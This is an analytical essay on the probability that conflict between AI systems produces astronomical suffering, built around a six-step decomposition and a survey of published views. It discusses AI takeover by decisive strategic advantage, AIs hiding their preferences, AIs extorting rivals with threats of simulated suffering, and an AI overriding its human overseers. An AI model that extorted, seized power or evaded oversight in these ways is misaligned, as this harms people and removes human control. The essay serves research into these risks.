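# How likely is AI conflict to cause astronomical suffering? The argument step by step

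## The claim and the six steps it requires

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far beyond all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. The term comes from a small literature on which long-term outcomes would be worse than human extinction and how they could come about. One proposed cause is conflict between powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In this scenario, one system threatens to create suffering to extract a concession from another system that cares about suffering, the two fail to reach a deal, and the first system carries out its threat. People disagree about how likely this sequence is, and about how to calculate its probability.

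### S-risks and their three kinds

Sources differ on how much suffering counts as astronomical. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk from a research organisation that works mainly on this problem, sets the threshold at severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires suffering several orders of magnitude above the current level, and notes that animal farming therefore doesn't qualify, even though it kills tens of billions of land animals a year. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, requires the suffering to be significant relative to the scale of the long-term future as a whole. Any probability estimate depends on which definition is used, because a civilisation spread over many galaxies could meet either of the first two thresholds while devoting a tiny share of its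 resources to anything that suffers, and still fall well short of DiGiovanni's.

S-risks also differ from extinction risks, though the two can coincide. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on an online forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. An AI that kept humans as pets, limiting their growth without making them miserable, would cause neither extinction nor astronomical suffering.

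Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects of an agent pursuing a goal. The efficient way to reach the goal involves a great deal of suffering, and the agent is indifferent or unwilling to spend more resources on a kinder method. Factory farming is a small-scale example, and the proposed cosmic versions include digital minds forced to do computational work and detailed simulations whose inhabitants can feel pain. Natural s-risks occur without a powerful agent. For example, wild animal suffering might be common on many planets. (If humans spread wildlife to those planets, Baumann counts the result as incidental.) In agential s-risks, someone causes suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge, or to put pressure on an opponent.

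The conflict pathway belongs to the agential kind, though it fits imperfectly because nobody involved needs to want suffering for its own sake. In a conflict between AIs, causing suffering can be purely a tactic, even if each side is indifferent to suffering or hates it. DiGiovanni separates this pathway from two other ways an AI might cause suffering deliberately. Training might select for spite or vengefulness, much as evolution apparently did in humans. Or training might almost succeed in giving an AI humane goals but, through an error, give it the opposite goals.

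The conflict pathway requires a threat and someone who carries it out, so it also excludes some of the harms a war could cause. Baumann points out that large-scale warfare with advanced technology could amount to an s-risk through the suffering of the combatants, and that war tends to encourage sadism and the desire for revenge. Those outcomes would count as s-risks from conflict, but not as cases of the conflict pathway.

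### One story and six steps

Suppose that two AI systems, Quarry and Haven, control most of the industry in the solar system. Quarry's goal is to build as much computer hardware as it can for an endless mathematical search, and it is indifferent to suffering. Haven's designers gave it goals that include preventing suffering. Neither can defeat the other without losing more than it is willing to lose. Quarry demands Haven's share of the asteroid belt and threatens to use some of its hardware to run enormous numbers of minds in agony if Haven refuses. Quarry has made a commitment, meaning that it has bound itself to carry out the threat even if it later prefers not to. Haven has committed never to give in to such demands, because a system that gives in once can expect more of them. Each had assumed that the other would give in. Haven refuses, Quarry runs the minds, and over the following centuries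 they suffer more than all the animals that have ever lived on Earth combined.

Quarry's demand is extortion because Quarry threatens to make Haven worse off than it would otherwise have been unless Haven concedes something. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, contrasts extortion with ordinary trade using the example of two people, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In a trade, both parties agree because the exchange leaves each of them at least as well off by their own standards.

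The story needs six things to happen.

1. Several AI systems, or groups using them, hold comparable power. Such a world is multipolar. If one system has already won, it has no rival to threaten.
2. At least one of them cares about suffering, including suffering that does not touch its own hardware or territory. This system is the potential target.
3. Another system, the threatener, turns to extortion and chooses the creation of suffering as its threat, in preference to trade, theft, sabotage or a threat to property.
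4. Bargaining fails. The parties end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some agreement that was available. Incompatible commitments, two commitments to demands that cannot both be met, are how it fails between Quarry and Haven.
5. The threatener carries out the threat after the refusal. This is execution, and it needs a step of its own because a threatener can also back down.
6. The suffering that follows is large enough and lasts long enough to count as astronomical.

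Any of the steps can fail to happen, and some of these failures are themselves bad. If Haven gives in, no s-risk occurs by this route, but Quarry gets the asteroids. Forethought similarly argues that when humans disagree about morality, the people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources through extortion even if no one ever carries out a threat. Extortion can therefore be very likely even if astronomical suffering from AI conflict is unlikely.

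### Multiplying the steps

Splitting an outcome into steps that must all occur, and estimating each step given the earlier ones, is a conjunctive decomposition. It rests on the chain rule of probability. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. For the conflict pathway, the product has six factors. The sixth is the probability that the suffering reaches astronomical scale, given that several powerful systems exist, one of them cares about suffering, and a rival has threatened it with suffering, been refused and carried out the threat. The rule is exact however strongly the steps depend on one another, because each factor is conditional on all the steps before it.

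Multiplying the unconditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), is a shortcut that would be justified if the steps were independent. Learning whether some steps occurred would then not change the probability of the others, so the conditional and unconditional probabilities would be the same. If the six steps were independent and each had a 50% probability, the probability of all six occurring would be 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64 (about 1.6%).

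If every step still has a 50% chance overall, but each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 16%. This is ten times the independent figure. If the earlier steps instead lower each later one to 30%, the product falls to about 0.12%. Someone who knew only the six unconditional figures could not tell these cases apart. We should expect this kind of dependence wherever the steps share a common cause, a background condition that changes the probability of several of them at once.

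The shortcut has a more basic fault for the later steps. A threatener can carry out a threat only after making it and being refused, so the unconditional probability of execution already includes the probabilities of the threat and the refusal. Suppose a threat occurs in 10% of possible futures, the target refuses in half of those, and the threatener follows through in half of the refusals. The unconditional probabilities of threat, refusal and execution are then 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Multiplying them gives 0.0125%, which is 200 times lower than the correct answer of 2.5%. The mistake is easy to make in conversation, where "how likely is it that an AI would really do that?" can mean either the unconditional probability of execution or its probability once a threat has been refused.

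The number of steps alone is a poor guide to the claim's probability. Six steps at 90% each give about 53%, while six at 10% give one in a million. Splitting a step with a probability of 25% into two steps at 50% lengthens the list without changing the product. But a longer list can lead people to estimate too low a total, because they may be reluctant to put any step near 100%. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. A vivid story can have the opposite effect and make the claim seem too likely. Baumann warns that people tend to take an example that comes readily to mind as more representative than it is. The story of Quarry and Haven has specific details, such as the asteroid belt and the mathematical search, that make it far less probable than the six general steps it illustrates.

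### Counting requirements and counting opportunities

A brief exchange on LessWrong covers much of the disagreement about the pathway. In February 2025, the user MattAlexander asked in *p(s-risks to contemporary humans)?* how likely a superintelligent AI would be to inflict severe suffering on people alive today or on simulations of their minds. A commenter suggested blackmail as a route. If at least one AI is aligned, meaning that its goals match human values, other AIs may have an incentive to create s-risks for living humans to pressure it.

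MattAlexander thought that this made sense, asked the commenter how probable it was, and listed what it would take. Someone would have to solve AI alignment. A second AI would have to appear before the aligned one could become a singleton, a single power without rivals. The misaligned AI would have to choose this form of blackmail over its other tactics. If the threat involved simulated people, the blackmailer would apparently have to solve the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all, and then prove to the other AI that the simulations could feel. The commenter replied that blackmail becomes likely in a multipolar scenario with 10 to 100 AIs.

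MattAlexander counted requirements and the commenter counted opportunities. Both approaches are legitimate, but neither count is complete. MattAlexander's list stops once the threat is in place, so it leaves out refusal, execution and scale. At least one of its requirements also looks too strong. Full proof that simulated minds can suffer seems unnecessary, because a target that considers this even moderately probable already has a reason to take the threat seriously.

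The commenter gave no derivation for the 10 to 100 figure, but one might go as follows. With ten AIs, one of them aligned, there are nine potential blackmailers; with a hundred there are 99. If each had an independent 5% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 37% in the smaller group and over 99% in the larger. The independence assumption again has a large effect, this time raising the estimate, because a consideration that deters one AI from blackmail may well deter all of them. Extra AIs also raise the probability of only some steps, and do not make it any easier to align the first one. "Likely" here described blackmail in a world already full of AIs, so it supplies at most a few factors of the product.

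The commenter also raised a point against the estimate. AIs that foresee blackmail would hide their real preferences, so neither humans nor other AIs could know which of them were aligned. A blackmailer would then have much less reason to threaten anyone with suffering, because it could not tell who cares about it.

### Who takes the pathway seriously, and who doubts it

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk regard conflict between AIs as a leading source of s-risk. In 2021 the center ranked several agential s-risks among the largest "in expectation" and argued for designing AI systems to be more cooperative. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation where powerful AI systems interact. The center also worries about malicious personas that language models can pick up in training, which are the subject of its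 experimental work.

The claim is about suffering "in expectation", which means the probability of an outcome multiplied by the amount of suffering in it. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance can outrank one with a one-in-ten chance if it involves more than a hundred times as much suffering. Someone can therefore rank conflict near the top and still think it will probably never produce an s-risk. Forethought argues similarly that, on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, executed threats could cancel most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of all resources.

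80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, presents the sceptical argument that agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering, and that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks. DiGiovanni, who favours work on s-risks, grants that direct empirical evidence for them is lacking, that most intelligent agents have better uses for the future than filling it with suffering, and that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Listing the steps in the conflict pathway adds to the doubt, because each step has an ordinary alternative. One system may win outright, or the survivors may not care about suffering. An agent considering a threat may gain more from trade, and one whose threat has been refused may see no point in spending resources on a punishment that can no longer change the answer.

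Sceptics also argue, at the fourth step, that very capable systems should, it seems, be able to avoid a fight that both sides would give something up to avoid. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* addresses this argument for AGIs, which are AI systems with general human-level abilities or better. A believer in the pathway has to defend either the claim that conflict is not bad by the AGIs' own standards or the claim that being capable enough to fight does not make them capable enough to avoid fighting.

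The argument from motives seems weaker against this pathway than against sadistic AIs. If most agents dislike suffering, few will create it for its own sake, but more will be vulnerable to threats of it, so the aversion that makes the third step look perverse also makes the second more probable. DiGiovanni adds that an AI would have an incentive to avoid an outcome that leaves all parties worse off, but human states have had the same incentive and still gone to war. DiGiovanni also argues that the known causes of war between rational parties would apply to AIs to the extent that they behave like rational players of a game.

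Few arguments have been published on either side, partly by choice. Forethought reports that public writing on threats is very limited because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, and says it has not looked into the issue closely. The shortage of detailed public models is therefore poor evidence that the pathway is improbable.

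## Several powerful AI systems at once

The first of the six steps requires at least two agents that can seriously harm each other, with neither able to disarm the other first. If Quarry could easily destroy Haven's defences, it would just take the asteroids. If Haven could shut down Quarry's hardware before any minds ran on it, Quarry couldn't carry out its threat.

Bales (2025) uses a similar test in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, calling a world multipolar if no single actor can behave with "confident impunity" when everyone else unites against it. By that standard, human civilisation has always been multipolar. Even after the Cold War, other countries and corporations could still check the United States. An actor that the others could not check would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in 2014 as advantages "sufficient to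 enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*).

Quarry can threaten Haven without being able to attack it, because the threat is to do something on Quarry's own hardware that Haven wants to prevent. Quarry only needs defences strong enough to keep Haven from stopping it. A power with 1% of the world's industry could in principle manage that, so "comparable power" is a somewhat stricter condition than this kind of threat requires.

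### Companies, copies and independent agents

Counting AI systems can badly overstate the number of rivals. Many companies build advanced AI, but a company that a government can raid or shut down does not count as a separate power in this argument.

Copies of one model may count as one power or several, depending on their goals. If all the copies aim to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe, they have little to fight over, since it makes no difference which copy controls the resources. Copies that each aim to survive, or to serve their own user, can be enemies even though their goals have the same description. Copies working for two hostile governments would therefore count as two powers if each stayed loyal to its own side.

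Separately trained systems may turn out alike, because developers use similar methods and data. Agents with quite different goals still amount to one power if they all answer to a government that can enforce its rulings. The clear case of multiple powers is several independent agents with conflicting goals and no authority over them.

### The argument from a decisive lead

Sceptics think a world with several powerful AI systems would be short-lived or would never arise. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) describes the reasoning behind a race to be the only winner. A developer would build the first AI that can improve itself, and that AI would quickly outpace slightly slower rivals, then cripple or destroy them. The plan depends on self-improvement being fast enough to turn a small head start into an overwhelming lead.

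Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, make the argument more precise with a model of two AIs. The lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. The attack time is how long an AI needs to plan and execute an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival, and the defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself. The model assumes that both AIs take equally long to become capable of attack or defence, so that period cancels out. The first AI ends up alone if

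attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 40 days to prepare, a defence takes 20, and the second AI is 30 days behind. The attack comes on day 40 but the defence would not be ready until day 50, so the first AI wins. If the lag is only 10 days, the defence is ready on day 30 and both survive. The first AI has an advantage because the second has to make up its lag as well as build its defence.

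Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will be quicker than defences, which is enough by itself to produce a single winner. Their evidence comes from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the budget to find just one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same flaw. With much larger budgets, the advantage may shift to the defender, who can find and repair nearly all the flaws.

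When they let the AIs choose whether to attack, the first AI almost always does so unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Additional AIs make a single winner less likely. The attacker has to defeat every rival in time, with its resources split among them, and an AI that does not know whether it is first has more reason to defend itself. (More AIs also mean more chances for someone to make a threat, which is a separate effect.)

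The model leaves out defences that exist before the race begins. A lagging AI project may belong to a state with nuclear weapons. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how advanced AI could redistribute power among nations, therefore considers whether one nation could disable other countries' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. Rivals may also act before the leader is ready. One of the post's scenarios is a stand-off in which the leading states remain similarly powerful until they agree on a treaty. Such deterrence lengthens the attack time, perhaps greatly.

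A common reply to the sceptics is that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees and have still formed many rival powers. This refutes the idea that great capability by itself produces a single ruler. It is weaker against the argument from a head start, because no human group ever gained the ability to redesign its own brains a few months before its neighbours did. This step depends on the gap between the first AI and the second, and we can infer little about that from the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

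Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives a reason to doubt that the gap between two AIs would ever be as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. Humans differ from chimpanzees largely because we have symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, and Vinding regards gaining these as an unrepeatable change from zero to one. If so, an AI that is merely smarter than its rivals would not have the same advantage over them, since they would have language and technology too.

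Human rivals may also have coexisted for reasons that do not apply to AIs. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* points out that people rarely stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union left each other's territory alone for fear of losing their own. An AI might lack this caution, depending on its goals. If it values twice the resources exactly twice as much, it should accept any such bet at better than even odds. An AI that can get nearly everything it wants with modest resources has little to gain from conquest.

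### Speed and the size of a lead

A lead of a few months can be trivial or decisive, depending on how much progress happens in that time. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold, a project six months ahead is 50 years ahead at today's pace. If spying, copying and the movement of staff sped up just as much, that lead would be as hard to keep as a 50-year lead is now. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the Forethought essay, argues that they would not speed up as much, because leaks and the spread of ideas happen at ordinary human speed. This seems right for know-how that passes from person to person, but less convincing for the theft of a finished model, which could give the thief most of the lead at once.

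A lead can also become decisive without an attack. In a Forethought essay, Davidson (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow everyone else. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is one year ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio widens. In a toy example, a country's output is 1 divided by the number of years left until its growth hits a physical limit, and the follower is always one year behind. When the leader has five years left, its output is 20% larger than the follower's. With one year left it is twice as large, and with a tenth of a year left it is eleven times as large.

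The follower would catch up once the leader reached the limit, unless the leader had already claimed resources that the follower needs. Davidson's scenarios include one country gaining control of more than 99% of world output, partly through resources in space. Even so, a rival with 1% of output and a secure deterrent could still make threats.

Slow and steady progress makes a multipolar outcome more likely, because a project a few months behind is then nearly as capable as the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that this lag shrinks as more projects enter the race and grows if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

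### The gap in late 2026

The leading laboratories' models are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of mid-2026, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, had lasted a little over three months.

In September 2026, the ranking of the leading AI models depended on the test. On a test of reasoning about long professional documents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, according to the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). On the firm's overall index that month, the two tied at 53, according to a post archived by The Code, while the best open-weight models scored 44.

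Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so they show what an actor without a leading laboratory could have. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

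The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

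All this is evidence against the idea that one developer is already far ahead, but we can infer much less from it about superintelligent systems. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a three-month lag lets the first AI win easily if an attack takes two weeks. Test scores don't measure how long attack or defence would take. They also come mostly from released models, so they would miss a lead that a laboratory kept secret. Followers stay close partly by learning from what leaders publish and sell, and a leader that wanted to pull away could stop publishing and selling.

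AISI cautions that its result covers only cyber capabilities and is not a prediction of whether open models will match the latest jumps in closed ones. A high score also doesn't give a system its own hardware, weapons or territory, and two equally capable models are not yet independent powers if their developers can switch them off.

### Treaties, mergers and late encounters

Several powers could merge before anyone makes a threat. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of a chapter from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes unification by treaty, which could let the powers avoid wars and arms races, settle space at the best overall pace and test new AI designs without rushing. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which the nuclear states put all frontier AI development in one inspected site and build a single superintelligence to serve them all. It also describes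 a possible treaty that AI systems would enforce once each side could verify that those systems comply.

A merger that removes every independent power eliminates this pathway, but a weaker treaty does so only if it covers threats and the parties cannot escape enforcement. The parties might also threaten one another while negotiating the treaty, and the obstacles to agreement may be greatest early on. Even a settled balance of power might not last, because the same summary of Bostrom's book mentions a second technological transition that could give one of several superintelligences a decisive advantage. A brief multipolar period would leave less time for threats, though fast-thinking systems might not need much time to make them.

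Separate powers could also appear later. A commenter discussing *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* grants that wars in space are possible if no singleton exists, but expects them to be rare. Settlements many light-years apart would be hard to govern from one place, and they could develop different goals. A single winner on Earth might prevent this by sending out only faithful copies of itself. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman considers a singleton overwhelmingly likely to be stable once it exists. Beren makes an exception for "grabby aliens", hypothetical civilisations that expand quickly through space, which no victory on Earth would remove. Anyone giving an estimate for this step should therefore say whether it covers the first decades after superintelligence or the whole future.

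### Published probabilities

No published figure gives the probability of this step as defined here, but a few address similar questions. A small play-money prediction market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, stood at 64% in a copy from April 2025. The full question asks whether there will be "only one superintelligence rather than multiple" for long enough that it becomes "more powerful than any single government". The remaining 36% is not the probability of a multipolar world, because it includes futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence and leaves out those in which one AI becomes stronger than any single government but later faces rivals.

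Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper gives a probability of at least 92% for a single winner. They use made-up inputs to show how the model works, with a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days. With other made-up inputs, in which an attack takes about twice as long as the lag, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* (written in April 2025 or later, since it discusses the *AI 2027* scenario) gives the most explicit estimate. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it attempts a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at one in four if the project attempts a unipolar outcome and three in four if it attempts a multipolar one. Overall, this makes the chances about 17% for a unipolar outcome, 25% for a multipolar outcome and 58% for existential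 catastrophe. "Multipolar" here means that "no nation has a DSA" (a decisive strategic advantage) until at least the end of the century.

The 25% cannot be used as the first factor in the product. It is based on the number of nations, and it includes the scenario in which they all share one superintelligence, so there are no rival AIs. The 58% covers every future in which AI destroys or disempowers humanity, whether one AI remains or several. The probability for this step would be 83% if all of those futures and all the multipolar ones contained several AIs, and close to zero if none did.

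## A system that cares about suffering

If Haven cared only about building telescopes, Quarry could run a trillion minds in agony and Haven would lose nothing by refusing its demands, because suffering on Quarry's hardware does not interfere with telescopes. Someone trying to extort Haven would threaten the telescopes instead, since a threat puts pressure on a target only if the target would rather concede than have it carried out.

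The target also has to care about suffering for its own sake. An AI that employs digital minds might want them free of pain only because pain slows them down. Quarry could exploit that by threatening to hurt them, but it would be threatening the AI's output, and threatening to cut the power would work just as well. The same AI would not care about agony in minds that do no work for it.

Quarry makes the threat because it believes Haven cares about suffering. If that belief is wrong, Haven refuses, and Quarry may carry out the threat anyway if it has already bound itself to do so. An s-risk could therefore happen even when the target doesn't care about suffering. This is probably a small part of the risk, since a threatener has good reason to check before it commits resources.

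### Who the target could be

Preventing suffering is one of Haven's final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. That is the simplest case. An AI could also have no view about suffering and just do what its owners want. If the owners care about suffering, Quarry can put pressure on them through the AI, which will hand over the asteroids if they tell it to or if it predicts that they would.

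Quarry could also threaten humans, if they still had something to concede, such as territory, legal authority or the power to switch off an AI. The threat could work even on humans who aren't altruists, because they care about their own pain. But only about eight billion people are alive, so their suffering would not be astronomical unless the threat also covered copies of their minds or the suffering lasted for an immense time.

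Together, these cases make the step easier to satisfy than it first appears, because no AI has to adopt all of human morality. DiGiovanni observes that most moral views favor preventing severe suffering, even though they differ on what is good, so humans from almost any moral tradition could qualify as targets to some degree.

Concern for people does not necessarily extend to digital minds. Forethought considers a future in which most people care little about digital beings, and suggests that a minority who did care could pay the others to treat digital beings better. That minority could also be extorted, because anyone willing to pay for better treatment of digital minds also has a reason to pay to stop cruelty to them. If the minority were very small, it would be a poor target, but only because it would have little to hand over.

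### Civilisations that hate suffering

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this reasoning to whole civilisations in an online discussion in 2017. He argued that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering. If nobody hated it, nobody could gain anything by threatening to create it. So someone who cares only about reducing suffering should not assume that the universe is better off with our descendants in it. Our descendants may hate suffering more than the average civilisation does, but that would also give others a reason to threaten them.

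"Almost all" is a strong claim, since side effects such as painful simulations could also cause s-risks. It makes more sense given Christiano's view that only optimised suffering, which someone deliberately makes as intense and plentiful as resources allow, matters much in this comparison. Christiano thought that, apart from conflict, the proposed scenarios were unlikely to produce such suffering, though causes nobody has thought of yet might. Someone who expects side effects to account for a large share of future suffering should reject "almost all", but can still accept that a threat to cause suffering requires someone who hates suffering.

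Christiano also distinguished between immature and mature civilisations that hate suffering. The immature ones probably provide much of the incentive to make threats but have almost no influence over what happens. The mature ones would add very little incentive. Christiano did not define maturity, but presumably a mature civilisation has worked out how to respond to extortion without rewarding it. Christiano guessed that mature civilisations of this kind reduce s-risk on balance, but warned that the guess had not had much thought.

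Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, replied that it seemed just as plausible that civilisations that hate suffering would reduce total suffering, for instance by stopping astronomical suffering that began in alien civilisations. Dai also thought that any answer given now would probably be wrong, and preferred to keep civilisation going until someone could answer the question properly. Christiano accepted that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for someone already committed to the view that only suffering counts.

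Dai and Christiano disagree less than they seem to, because Dai was talking about the total amount of expected suffering and Christiano about where s-risks come from. Suppose a caring civilisation creates a 1% chance that a threat is carried out, but also prevents an equally bad accidental s-risk that had a 5% chance of happening. Its concern for suffering then makes the conflict pathway possible, but expected suffering still falls. Dai's reply is a good reason not to regard concern for suffering as harmful overall, but it doesn't lower the probability of this step.

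### How alignment supplies a target

Whether a target exists depends heavily on alignment. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, describes the case of complete failure. An AI that takes over might have no interest in suffering and no use for it, and everyone who did care might be dead, which would rule out s-risks from conflict. The same holds for several misaligned AIs, if none of them cares. They could fight over every asteroid in the solar system without any of them having a reason to threaten suffering. (The exceptions are surviving humans with something to concede, and alien civilisations.)

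If alignment succeeds even once, there is probably a target for threats to cause suffering. Suppose that two developers each build a powerful AI, and that each AI has the same independent chance of caring about suffering. If that chance is 10%, the probability that at least one AI cares is 19%. At 50% it is 75%, and at 90% it is 99%. The probability that exactly one cares is 18%, 50% and 18% respectively. So if only an indifferent AI would make such a threat, the danger is greatest when each AI has a 50% chance of caring, and it falls as alignment improves beyond that point. Separately trained AIs may well turn out alike, which would make mixed outcomes rarer. Some risk would remain even if both AIs cared, since each could still threaten suffering as a tactic.

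People disagree more about partial success. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, answered MichaelStJules by comparing building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that wants what humans want. Missing the board scores zero, because an AI that wants paperclips, or wants its camera to show only white, would have no reason to create minds that suffer. Some areas of the board have very negative scores, because an AI with a garbled version of human goals might pursue suffering.

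Byrnes expects developers to build AI with goals close to human values even without safety researchers. Everyone wants an AI to do roughly what they ask, and the obvious techniques should achieve that, so safety research would mostly bring the AI's goals closer still. Byrnes limits this claim to one type of AI design and grants that others might produce random goals despite reasonable efforts. Even if every AI ended up with goals close to human values, MichaelStJules was not convinced that bringing them closer would help. An AI closer to human values might create more sentient beings and might face greater risks from conflict with others.

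The objection seems right for the conflict pathway. The AI at the bullseye cares about suffering as much as humans do, which makes it a better target for threats than a garbled version that barely notices suffering. Byrnes concedes that an AI fully aligned with human values would be exposed to threats from other AIs in a way that other designs would not. The dartboard argument is more convincing when applied to the AI's own behaviour, because an AI at the bullseye would not create suffering by mistake.

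An essay on the website Reducing Suffering suggests that s-risk might rise with early progress on alignment and fall with later progress, because getting alignment almost right could cause astronomical suffering. It calls this a "Laffer-type curve", after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate goes up. Many near misses, such as an AI that pursues the opposite of its intended goal, could cause suffering without conflict. The near miss that matters for conflict is an AI that cares about suffering but cannot cope with extortion.

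*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes this case. A hyperexistential risk is an outcome worse than the quick death of everyone. Suppose that designers align an AI with V, a function that correctly ranks every outcome by human values, but are not sure they have made the AI immune to extortion. Because the AI now shares human values, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the outcome that V ranks lowest, which is the worst outcome by human values.

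Yudkowsky proposes building early AIs that do limited tasks and lack a full account of human values. Their trainers would give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the AI could not tell them apart. Such an AI would have no reason to concede more to prevent torture than to prevent death. But the humans in charge of it would still know the difference, so if they could learn of a threat and tell the AI to give in, a threatener could target them instead.

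Handling threats may therefore be a separate problem from alignment. Alignment research mostly deals with AIs that do not know or do not want what humans want. The target of extortion already knows that the threatened outcome is bad, but must work out how to respond without encouraging more threats or having too many of them carried out. Humans who keep control of their AI can choose a policy and improve it as they learn more. An AI that overrode its humans and resisted threats might make executed threats rarer, but the benefit would come from its knowledge of how to resist them, which it could just as well share with humans who stayed in charge. This fits DiGiovanni's view that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

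The two problems overlap in one way. A target that is unsure how much suffering matters is easier to extort than one that is sure happiness can make up for suffering. The sure target could refuse and use the resources it kept to create enough happy lives to outweigh the threatened suffering, at least if producing happiness takes about the same resources as producing suffering.

### How much concern is enough

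Suppose that Haven gives suffering a weight of w and everything else it could do with its resources a weight of 1 − w. Choose the units so that a system with equal weights would give up exactly one unit of resources to prevent one unit of suffering. Quarry demands D units of resources and threatens S units of suffering. If we ignore the effect on future threats, Haven does better by conceding when

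w × S > (1 − w) × D

If suffering has 1% of Haven's weight, S must be more than 99 times D. If suffering has 99%, S only has to exceed about a hundredth of D. Quarry would therefore need to threaten about 9,800 times as much suffering to get the same concession from the 1% system as from the 99% system. The lower weight gives a lot of protection if suffering takes many resources to produce, but very little if Quarry can copy a suffering mind billions of times using almost none. Any threat that does work on the 1% system must also be much larger, so more suffering is at stake if something goes wrong.

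This calculation assumes that the badness of suffering grows in proportion to its amount, but many agents might have a limit to their concern. Suppose that a system with equal weights would consider no amount of suffering worse than losing everything Haven owns. If Haven gave suffering a 1% weight, it would then never give up more than about 1% of its resources, however many minds Quarry threatened to run. With a 99% weight, it could still lose everything. Such a limit protects a weakly concerned system much better than a small weight alone.

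The 1% system is more vulnerable if its other goals also have limits. Forethought argues that selfish wants usually run out faster than altruistic ones, so someone rich enough could spend almost everything on doing good even with a weak preference for it. If the other 99% of Haven's goals need only a few asteroids, it would value the rest of the belt mainly as a means of preventing suffering, and might give up all of the rest to stop Quarry. Forethought gives evidence that humans have not behaved this way so far. Billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth without spending the principal, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that. Systems built to pursue fixed goals may be more consistent, though nobody knows what limits their goals will have.

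Even a Haven that cares about almost nothing but suffering might not surrender. It would use the asteroids to prevent suffering elsewhere, so it should refuse whenever it could prevent more suffering with them than Quarry threatens to create. It is most vulnerable when there is little other suffering to prevent, because the asteroids are then worth almost nothing to it except as a ransom.

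## Choosing suffering as the threat

Haven might give up most of its asteroids to prevent suffering, but Quarry could instead buy them, seize them or threaten Haven's factories. The argument's third step happens only if Quarry decides to extort Haven and to do it by threatening to cause suffering.

### Extortion, retaliation and trade

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what each agent would have done if it had simply pursued its own goals. Trade leaves both agents better off than the default, while an executed threat leaves the victim worse off and usually gains the extortionist nothing. Retaliation harms both sides, but it is a response to something harmful or uncooperative that one of them did.

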